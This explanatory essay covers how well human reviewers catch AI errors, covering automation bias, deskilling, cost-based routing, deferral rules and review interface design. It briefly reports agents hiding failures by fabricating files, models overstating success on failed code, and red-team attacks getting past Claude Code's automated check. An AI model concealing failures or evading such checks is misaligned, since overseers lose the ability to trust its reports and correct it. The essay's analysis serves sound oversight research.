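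The researchers suggest that vigilance declined because most drafts were fine. That's possible, but four faulty drafts in 18 is a high rate, and 18 messages is not many to review. Automation bias seems more likely, especially since 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The figures also don't show how many of these doctors would have missed the blood clot when writing the reply themselves, so some of the missed errors may be medical mistakes they would have made without a draft.

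*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live hospital pilots rarely used the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Doctors may be more careful with real patients than in a simulation. But the pilots measured edits rather than errors caught, and Biro and colleagues' results show that editing a draft doesn't guarantee catching its errors.

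The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* comes closer to isolating the effect of wrong advice. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors did not have to consult the recommendations and could use other diagnostic resources. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

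Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because the second group received faulty advice in only half of its cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest.

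The trial shows that training and freedom of choice didn't protect these doctors from the model's errors. It can't show whether they would have done better without the model, because both groups had access to it. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice in the same cases. If a doctor would have got a case wrong alone, right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, her error adds to the gap even though the bad advice did her no harm. In the refund shop, an example of harm would be a clerk who knows the right answer but gives it up because the model's answer is different. A third group without any AI would have separated this harm from the loss of good advice.

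The two small medical studies and the large Claude Code experiment also differ in almost every other way, but in all three, professional reviewers missed a large share of errors they had the training to recognise. If the refund clerk caught 35% of errors, the highest rate that Biro and colleagues' results allow for any of their four errors, 65 of the shop's 100 daily mistakes would still reach customers. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, about 86 would. Neither figure is a forecast for refunds, but a shop that relies on a clerk to catch nearly all of the model's mistakes would need evidence that its own clerks do much better.

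### Whether reviewing makes people worse at it

The experiments so far tested reviewers with the skills they already had. Bainbridge was also concerned with how those skills change over the years. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may no longer be good at running it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Similarly, a refund clerk who spent ten years deciding on refunds can use that experience to review the model's proposals,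 but her successor may never have decided on a refund.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that such losses can appear quickly. It covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the video image during the procedure. The software uses image recognition rather than generative AI. Doctors still did some examinations without it, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without the software. The share of these in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

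The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. But this was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have lost the habit of searching, which might return quickly once the software is gone. The study also did not measure whether they overlooked the software's mistakes. It shows a plausible danger for reviewers of generative models, but not how large that danger is.

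Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this line of thought to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies currently design and deploy agents makes this worse. They say an agent's user has to pursue his own goal, approve actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences, all at once. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than he can read them, so he takes shortcuts to keep up. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

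These shortcuts usually save effort, but according to Mitchell and colleagues they also make users less able to oversee the agent. As the agent takes over more of the work, users have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and they lose track of the state of the task. Eventually they can no longer judge what they are approving. People who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise one. Bainbridge made the same argument about control systems.

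The new part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a possible feedback loop between oversight and training. Developers often train models on people's approvals and ratings. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, and if the developer counts this approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer is then less likely to look closely and approves more actions without checking them properly. This can happen without any developer intending it, because an action can be approved without being correct or carefully examined. They present the loop as a potential risk, and their evidence is indirect, such as findings that users prefer models that flatter them. Showing that the loop happens would require following the same agent and its overseers through several rounds of training.

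One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is running. They add that agents improve faster than people can adjust, and cite users' own reports of flagging attention and early brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. The contrast with search engines is a good reply, but the other evidence is thinner, because self-reports don't measure missed errors and writing an essay isn't supervision. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which is some sign of adaptation.

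Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree but argue that an explanation only helps someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it. The explanation can also be wrong, and it can increase trust that the system doesn't deserve. Nor can an interface make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Several of their remedies are therefore organisational, such as rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the task without AI.

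The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as models get better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, that the law requires oversight now, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward outputs that keep them inattentive. But they don't consider that a better model can reduce the number of errors that get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the shop's model improves from 100 mistakes a day to ten, and the clerk, who now rarely sees an error, goes from catching 35% to catching none. The number of mistakes reaching customers still falls from 65 to ten. Customers are much better off, provided that the remaining mistakes aren't more serious than those the clerk used to stop. That condition may well fail in Claude Code, where one deleted database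 can outweigh a thousand small faults.

Mitchell and colleagues have a strong case, supported by experiments, that approving an agent's actions all day is a poor way to catch its errors. Their case that this work permanently damages the people who do it is weaker, because it relies mostly on evidence from older forms of automation, short studies and a reasonable analogy.

### Where review works

Review has also succeeded, sometimes by a wide margin. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical notes, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common, so nobody had reason to assume that a note was correct. The notes also had to match what the doctor had dictated. A doctor who dictated "no chest pain" knows that "chest pain" is wrong without having to evaluate any reasoning.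 The refund clerk is in a similar position if the order record and the letter are on her screen and she only has to check that the model copied the right amount.

Catching errors this way takes time, and reviewers still miss some. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, about nine times as long as the refund clerk has for each proposal. Omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. A clerk who compares the model's summary with the customer's letter can see that the number of glasses is wrong, but if the summary leaves out the hospital stay, she has to remember to ask why the customer wrote so late.

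Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to a model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Doctors who had already reached a judgement could use the model's explanation to test it. To apply this, the shop would have the clerk read the letter about the glasses and settle on an amount before she sees the model's €30. She would then notice any disagreement automatically, but she would also be doing nearly all the work the model was supposed to save, so the shop could hardly afford to do this for every case.

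Pointing reviewers to the doubtful cases takes less effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, yellow or red rating based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The experiment supports giving reviewers warnings, but the improvement depended partly on the three models that produced them. If those models had made the same mistake as the first, the rating would have been green, and the doctor might have had even less reason to check.

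Motivation seems to help too. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that people were less prone to automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Her finding supports what Sterz and colleagues expected of accountability.

None of these conditions helps much if the reviewer is worse at the task than the model. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task, asking which of the computer's decisions a human should accept if human judgement wasn't good enough to make them. Research on people working with AI supports her to some extent. Medical Economics describes an analysis in which adding a human to double-check the work significantly lowered performance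 when the AI alone was better than the human alone. Reviewers can miss errors, and they also introduce one whenever they overturn a right answer. The same article reports that people distrust algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate, and that this distrust is strongest in highly trained experts.

Experts can thus accept a model's wrong answers or reject its right ones. The refund clerk is probably at least as good as the model at deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline, since she knows the shop and can ring the customer, but she may well be worse at checking 1,000 delivery dates against a 30-day limit. The call workers in Allegheny County who overrode many of the child-welfare software's errors could draw on what they knew about the families as well as on the score. Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they have information that the model lacks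 and enough time to use it.

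## Which cases should go to a person

The refund shop can't carefully review every case. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking a day's 1,000 requests takes more than 33 hours. The shop therefore has to choose which requests a person sees, and it can make much of that choice with arithmetic.

### When a review pays for itself

For a single request, let p be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, and L the loss from a wrong decision. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With a review, the shop pays r for the clerk's time. She catches a share c of the wrong decisions, so a loss of p·(1 − c)·L remains. She also overturns a share f of the right decisions, which adds (1 − p)·f·L. Review is therefore cheaper than no review when

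p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·L

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is the cost of her time plus the loss she causes. Solving for p gives the threshold above which a request is worth reviewing:

p > (r/L + f) / (c + f)

The following figures are invented. Suppose the shop now has a better model that gets 5% of decisions wrong. A wrong decision costs $40 on average, and a two-minute review costs $1. The clerk catches 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 2% of the right ones. The threshold is (0.025 + 0.02) / 0.62, or about 7.3%. The average request has a 5% chance of being decided wrongly, which is below the threshold.

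| Daily cost | No review | Review of everything | Review of 200 selected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time | $0 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Errors the clerk never saw | $2,000 | $0 | $400 |
| Errors she saw and missed | $0 | $800 | $640 |
| Right decisions she overturned | $0 | $760 | $128 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,560 | $1,368 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing. The last column assumes that the shop can pick out 200 requests containing 40 of the day's 50 errors. The model is then wrong on 20% of these requests and on 1.25% of the other 800. The whole saving comes from picking out the requests that are more likely to contain errors. If the shop picked 200 requests at random, they would contain about ten errors, and the total would be $2,112.

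A catch rate of 60% is also generous. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for testers of Claude Code, the threshold rises to about 29%, and even the 200 selected requests aren't worth reviewing. The catch rate also tends to fall as requests pile up or errors become rare, so the shop would have to measure it on the cases it sends to the clerk.

Now suppose the shop also sells furniture to hotels, where a wrong decision costs $10,000. The dollar of the clerk's time spent on each review hardly matters any more, but the threshold for review only falls to 3.2%, because overturning a right decision now costs $10,000 too. For 1,000 such requests with the same error rates, no review costs $500,000, reviewing everything costs $391,000, and reviewing only the 200 riskiest costs $292,200. Reviewing the other 800 would prevent six errors and introduce about 16.

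However, the two kinds of mistake often cost different amounts. A $10,000 payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, while holding up a legitimate refund might cost $40 in apologies. If every model error costs $10,000 and every wrongful overturn by the clerk costs $40, the threshold drops to 0.03%. Reviewing every case then costs $201,760, compared with $260,328 for reviewing the 200 riskiest. High stakes justify reviewing every case if the reviewer's own mistakes are cheap or very rare.

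### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970 for programs that sort things into classes and have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is treated as a fifth as bad as an error. The program should then answer only if it gives the most likely class a probability above 80%. It would answer at either 88% or 96%, so it only needs to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

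In the shop, a review costs one-fortieth as much as an error, so under Chow's rule the model would decide alone only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right. The review formula gives the same error threshold, 2.5%, for a clerk who catches every error and never overturns a right decision. Allowing for the clerk's own mistakes raises the threshold to 7.3%.

Chow also described the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that the first rejections remove the most error and later ones remove less. Chow's rule is optimal only if the program has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when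 the probability estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could set one threshold for damaged goods and another for late returns.

Selective prediction sets the threshold to meet a target instead of basing it on the cost of an error. The shop might decide that at most 1% of the decisions the model makes alone may be wrong, or that the clerk can handle 200 cases a day. Researchers call the share of cases the model decides alone its coverage. Selective prediction is convenient when nobody knows what an error costs, but the shop still has to justify its target.

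Neither method accounts for how accurate the person is, but learning to defer does. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives its basic rule. If errors cost the same whoever makes them and the expert's time is free, the system should defer whenever the model's probability for its best answer is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that case. For example, the model might be 99% likely to be right about a delivery date and the clerk 97%, so the model should keep the case. For the broken glass, the figures might be 70% and 95%, so the clerk should decide. If the shop counts her time at $1, it should ask her only when she is at least 2.5 percentage points more likely to be right than the model.

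Mozannar and Sontag show how this rule can fail if we train the model first, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and then compare the two. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The model can only separate its two classes with a straight line. If we train it alone, we have to fit one line to both groups, and that line probably suits neither. If the expert handled the larger group, we could fit the line to the smaller one.

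One method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training example, the system gets credit for the correct class, and also for "defer" if the human expert got that example right. A shop that rents a large language model usually can't retrain it this way. But it could train a small, separate deferral program on past requests for which it knows the model's decision, the clerk's decision and the right one. It would have to update this program whenever it changed the model or the clerk.

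### Estimating the chance of an error

All these rules need an estimate of p for each request, and the easiest source is the model's own stated confidence. Earlier benchmark results suggested that this confidence does not identify failures well. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 programming tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. After reviewing the finished code, Gemini gave an average success probability of 77%, although it had solved only 22% of the tasks. Depending on the model, a success received a higher estimate than a failure in 51% to 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, perhaps because seeing plausible-looking code raises a model's confidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

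Checking agreement between repeated runs takes more computation but often works better. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models predict which of two texts people would prefer. They ran each comparison five times, each time with a few example judgements that stood in for a different human annotator, and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. On one dataset of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one in 55% of pairs, compared with 64% for the probability the model assigned to its answer and 72% for agreement between the simulated annotators.

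The shop could also ask a second model, but agreement between models can mislead. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the programming tasks began, whether the attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those predictions were right. This instruction also brought stated confidence closer to the actual success rate. But it lowered GPT's confidence about equally on good and bad code, so it corrects the average without helping the shop choose cases for review.

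The last option is a trained router, a program that learns from past cases where to send new ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes FrugalGPT, which tries models in order of increasing cost and stops once a scoring program rates an answer as good enough. A person could be the final step in such a chain. A router can also use facts that the model's confidence may not reflect, such as the price of the goods or how often similar requests have gone wrong. To train the router, the shop needs past cases with known outcomes.

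### Leaving the decision to the model

An agent decides at every step whether to act or ask a person, unless the software around it decides. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied how eight models make this choice in tasks such as predicting whether a lender will approve a loan. Each prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that a certain rule is right 91% of the time. The language model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person.

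All eight models escalated fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. GPT-5-mini acted on its own in most cases once the stated accuracy exceeded 53%, while GPT-5-nano needed 91%. A line fitted to the results for Llama 3.3 70B implies that it would usually escalate even at 100%. If an error costs four times as much as a review and the reviewer is always right, the correct threshold is 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini this cost ratio and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%.

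DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to write out the cost calculation, after which it chose correctly almost every time. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model generated its own, which was usually too high, and its score fell to about 84%. The difficult part is estimating p. Once a business has an estimate, a line of code can compare it with the threshold, so there is little reason to have the model do it.

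More recent tests cover permission as well as accuracy. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a file to the trash or to delete it permanently. Across pairs of this type, the rate at which models chose to act without asking fell by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model, when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

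In that test, the models judged an action that somebody else had proposed. When they had to do the task themselves with tools, every model stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A shop that tests its agent by asking "Would you pay this refund?" may therefore overestimate how often the agent will check with the clerk. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because three computer-science students supplied the human judgements, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. Three of the models applied explicit written rules almost perfectly when Pochampally tested them. "Ask before any refund above $50" should therefore work much better than "Ask when appropriate", and a limit inside the payment function doesn't depend on the model.

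An agent that asks a person may still not learn what it needs. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou report early results from 43 planning tasks with missing or outdated information. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that wouldn't change it. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. For example, if a refund agent asks only "Shall I pay?", a clerk may say yes despite knowing that a colleague has already settled the matter by phone.

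### Thresholds with a guarantee

If a shop sets its threshold by trial and error, a run of lucky cases may make the model look safer than it is. Jung and colleagues use a statistical test to allow for luck. They take about 500 cases that people have already judged and begin with a very strict confidence threshold, at which the model decides few cases alone. They count how often the model disagrees with people in those cases and calculate the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count. They lower the threshold step by step, repeating the calculation each time, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the target.

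With a target of 90% agreement with people on text summaries, the procedure met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and the models settled 55.7% of the cases. When the researchers took GPT-4's confidence at face value, GPT-4 settled 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits. The models settle fewer cases with the guarantee, which applies to the average over many cases rather than to any single one. It also covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong.

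The shop can manage the checking required. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of the decisions above a fixed threshold are wrong, it has to check a random sample of 230 and find no errors. If it finds an error, it needs a larger sample.

If a model is wrong too often, no method of choosing cases can avoid sending many of them to a person. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculates the minimum share. If the model's error rate is μ and the target error rate for the answers it keeps is α, the system must hand over at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of requests. With 50 errors in 1,000 requests and a target of 1%, it must hand over at least 41, even if it can identify every error perfectly. On one set of factual questions, small open models were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would mean handing over at least 78%.

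The same approach works for actions. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) put a second model between a phone agent and the phone. This model scores the risk of every tap before the agent makes it, and the system stops any tap that scores above a limit. The researchers set the limit using labelled past actions. They say a 1% budget means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system stops. If the system stops half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful.

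### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A refund shop breaks this assumption whenever it adds a product range or changes its courier. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A common method that adjusts the threshold as results come in failed just as often. Changing only the order of the cases can also make a method miss its target. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), two standard methods missed their targets in all ten runs when medical exam questions arrived in a non-random order. The paper's own method, designed to meet its target at every point in the sequence, did so in every run.

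*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows how far a guarantee can weaken. If 10% of the shop's requests are suddenly of a kind it has never tested, a 1% limit on errors becomes a limit of 11%. Fresh cases with known answers restore the original limit. Such changes don't always weaken a guarantee. Jung and colleagues' guarantee held when they tested it on texts from different models than those used to set the threshold, though this was a mild change because the task stayed the same.

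Even when conditions stay the same, a guarantee on the overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. An overall rate of 1% allows ten errors in 1,000 requests. If only 20 of those requests come from hotels, all ten errors could be among them, and the model would be wrong on half of its most expensive cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore sets a separate threshold for each type of action. The shop could do the same for hotels, but it would need more than 11 days to collect 230 hotel requests to check.

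### Confident errors

In the worked example, ten of the 50 daily errors are among the 800 requests that the clerk never sees. Every method of estimating p relies on some sign of doubt, and these errors show none. If the model consistently misreads the rule on part refunds, repeated runs will give the same wrong answer, and a second model may make the same mistake. If the warehouse scanned the wrong parcel, the record will show that the kettle came back unused, and any model that relies on the record will reasonably give a confident answer.

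Such errors are common in hard tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, so an organization that accepted everything at or above that level would have let most of the failures through. One failed fix to a library catalogue added a missing field in a single plausible line, and the model reviewing it gave it an 85% chance of being right. When the researchers told the model to look for problems, it found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and it lowered its estimate to 25%.

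Stricter thresholds are of limited use here because Gemini's estimates were close to 100% for both successes and failures. Any threshold strict enough to stop the failures would have stopped nearly everything.

### Actions that need a person whatever the confidence

For some actions, businesses shouldn't rely on confidence scores at all. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, part of a course on language models, suggests asking how costly a mistake is, whether the action is reversible, whether it needs judgement or accountability, and whether it affects someone's rights, access, safety or important opportunities. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, also considers reversibility and authority separately from confidence. Under that design, an agent with some remaining doubt may go ahead with a warning if the action is reversible,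 but an action that requires independent authority has to wait for a person.

The cost rule should be set aside for very large losses because nobody can measure p precisely enough to apply it. Suppose an agent could delete the shop's entire order database, at a loss of $2 million. If a needless delay costs nothing and the clerk catches 60% of mistaken deletions, a $1 review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a mistake is above about one in 1.2 million. A confidence score of 99.9% can't show that the risk is lower than that. To show it with 90% confidence, the shop would need almost 2.8 million deletions without a mistake.

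L depends on how easily a mistake can be reversed. If the shop can restore a deleted file from the trash, a mistaken deletion takes a few minutes to fix. A payment is harder to recover, but if the shop holds it for a day before releasing it, the shop can cancel it during that day, and the payment may no longer need approval.

When a decision affects people's rights, the result of the formula depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the agent labels a customer a fraudster and closes her account. To the shop, L is perhaps a year's profit from one customer, but she may lose her store credit and be unable to get anyone to listen to her. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will conclude that her case isn't worth a two-minute review. Under Robodebt, the harm from its errors likewise fell on the people it wrongly accused. Besides catching errors, requiring a person's approval gives the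 customer someone with the authority to change the decision.

None of this makes the person better at spotting mistakes. If the shop adds every mildly sensitive action to the list, the clerk will soon approve everything routinely, including database deletions. The list therefore has to stay short, and an agent that never needs to delete the database shouldn't have permission to.

### Checking the cases nobody flagged

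If the clerk reviews only the 200 selected requests, the shop can't know that there are ten errors among the other 800. If there were 50, it would notice only some extra complaints. Similarly, a router that learns only from reviewed cases can't learn from the errors it failed to flag, because nobody reviewed them.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged requests to see whether their error rate is still 1.25%, far below the cost rule's 7.3% threshold for review. Checking 40 a day at five minutes each costs the shop $100 of the $632 that selective review saves compared with no review. If the shop finds ten errors in the 800 requests it checks over 20 days, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.3%.

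That assumes the checker notices every error. A clerk who catches only 60% of them would find six and report an error rate of 0.75%. The people who check the sample therefore have to be more careful than ordinary reviewers, for example by deciding each request themselves before they see the model's answer.

Random checks also offer the best chance of finding a mistake the model makes repeatedly and with high confidence. If the model mishandles eight of the 800 unflagged requests each day in the same way, a daily sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Over a week, the chance is about 94%. Checking the sample also gives the shop the correct answers it needs to reset its threshold after a change. Kotte's results show why these must include cases the system let through, since the threshold can't adapt without data on their outcomes.

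A purely random sample will contain few requests of any rare type. The shop could therefore take 20 requests at random and another 20 from hotels and new product lines. When it estimates the overall error rate, it has to weight the two groups by their true share of requests, or the extra requests from hotels and new product lines will make the estimate too high.

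## Designing the review itself

The cost calculation assumed that the clerk catches 60% of the wrong decisions among the 200 requests she reviews each day, but that share depends partly on how the shop arranges her screen and her day. Those requests contain 40 errors at $40 each, so every percentage point added to her catch rate saves $16 a day. A design that adds a minute to each review costs $100 a day, and pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by a little over six points without making her overturn more correct decisions.

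### What the reviewer sees

The model's summary is quicker to read than the customer's letter, but it includes any mistake the model made in reading the letter. An agent's summary may also differ from what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or quietly substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

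Making the documents available doesn't ensure that anyone opens them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people do writing tasks with a language model. Five read the source material before using the model, and the other seven turned to the source material only after a plan and a finished draft were on the screen.

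Automated reviewers need context too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check that Anthropic uses in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of these artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The extra information helps because sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. Likewise, a €5 refund for a broken glass is right unless the shop already paid it last week, so the clerk's screen has to show earlier refunds.

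All this takes time to read. The shop could have the model mark the sentence it relied on, and code could confirm that the sentence is in the letter. But the mark may draw the clerk's attention away from an unmarked sentence about the hospital stay.

### Before or after the reviewer has a view

Designers can make people think before they accept advice by using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Medicine used these, for example as checklists, long before language models existed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

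In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. A comparison group had no AI help.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
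| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. Calculating from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so forcing may have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Forcing therefore suits requests on which the model is often wrong, or on which its errors do much more harm than the clerk's.

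The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. A clerk with 1,000 requests a day has 29 seconds for each, which is less than the waiting time alone. With 200 requests a day, the shop has time for either design.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. But participants who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. An organization that lets its reviewers vote on the interface may therefore choose one with which they catch fewer errors. The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was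 wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance.

The participants were laypeople taking a 15-minute quiz, and a clerk who reviews refunds all year might learn to click through any forcing step. Language models also produce advice that is longer and less uniform than an ingredient name, a difference that Ghosh and colleagues' experiment addresses.

### A plan, an action or a finished result

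Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review a model's plan for a piece of writing and the draft based on it. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about what each step took for granted. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no questions.

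People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who imagined changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people with no questions. In a second analysis, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions group had about half the odds of a correct judgement compared with the group with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment is therefore weak support for adding questions to a plan. As in the nutrition study, participants' opinions didn't match the measured effects. They found the combination of both exercises most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce their acceptance of errors.

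In the interviews, the questions changed where people looked. Some who had skipped the plan now read it, and several went back to the source document. An organization might get the same effect more simply by showing the letter on the screen first.

People seem more willing to dispute plans than single actions, as Claude Code's rejection rates suggest. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, or learn something halfway through that makes the plan wrong. Approving every action avoids this problem but brings back approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an intermediate level, where the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. In the glasses example, the clerk would see one list with a €5 refund, a letter and a note in the file, instead of three separate requests for permission. This works only if none of the changes has taken effect yet.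 Actions that the shop can't hold back, such as a message to the courier, still need approval one at a time.

### Approving, giving reasons or comparing

With a plain "approve" button, a clerk can finish without reading anything, and careful and careless approvals leave the same record. Requiring a reason slows her down and leaves something to audit. But if she has to write one only when she disagrees with the model, agreeing becomes the easier choice, which is the problem Sterz and colleagues saw in override reports. The shop should require a reason whether she agrees or disagrees, or not require one at all. Even if a reason is always required, she can paste the same one, such as "complies with policy", into every case.

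Showing the reviewer what will change gives her something specific to judge. The program can display the change to the customer's record, such as "refunded: €0 → €30", next to the claim for one glass. Code should produce this display from the pending transaction, since a model's description of it could be wrong. But the display contains only what will change, so if the agent failed to record that the courier damaged the parcel, the display won't show the omission.

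### Three orders of work

In the most common arrangement, the model drafts and a person checks the draft. This saves the most labour, but nearly all the experiments in which reviewers missed large shares of errors used this arrangement or a similar one.

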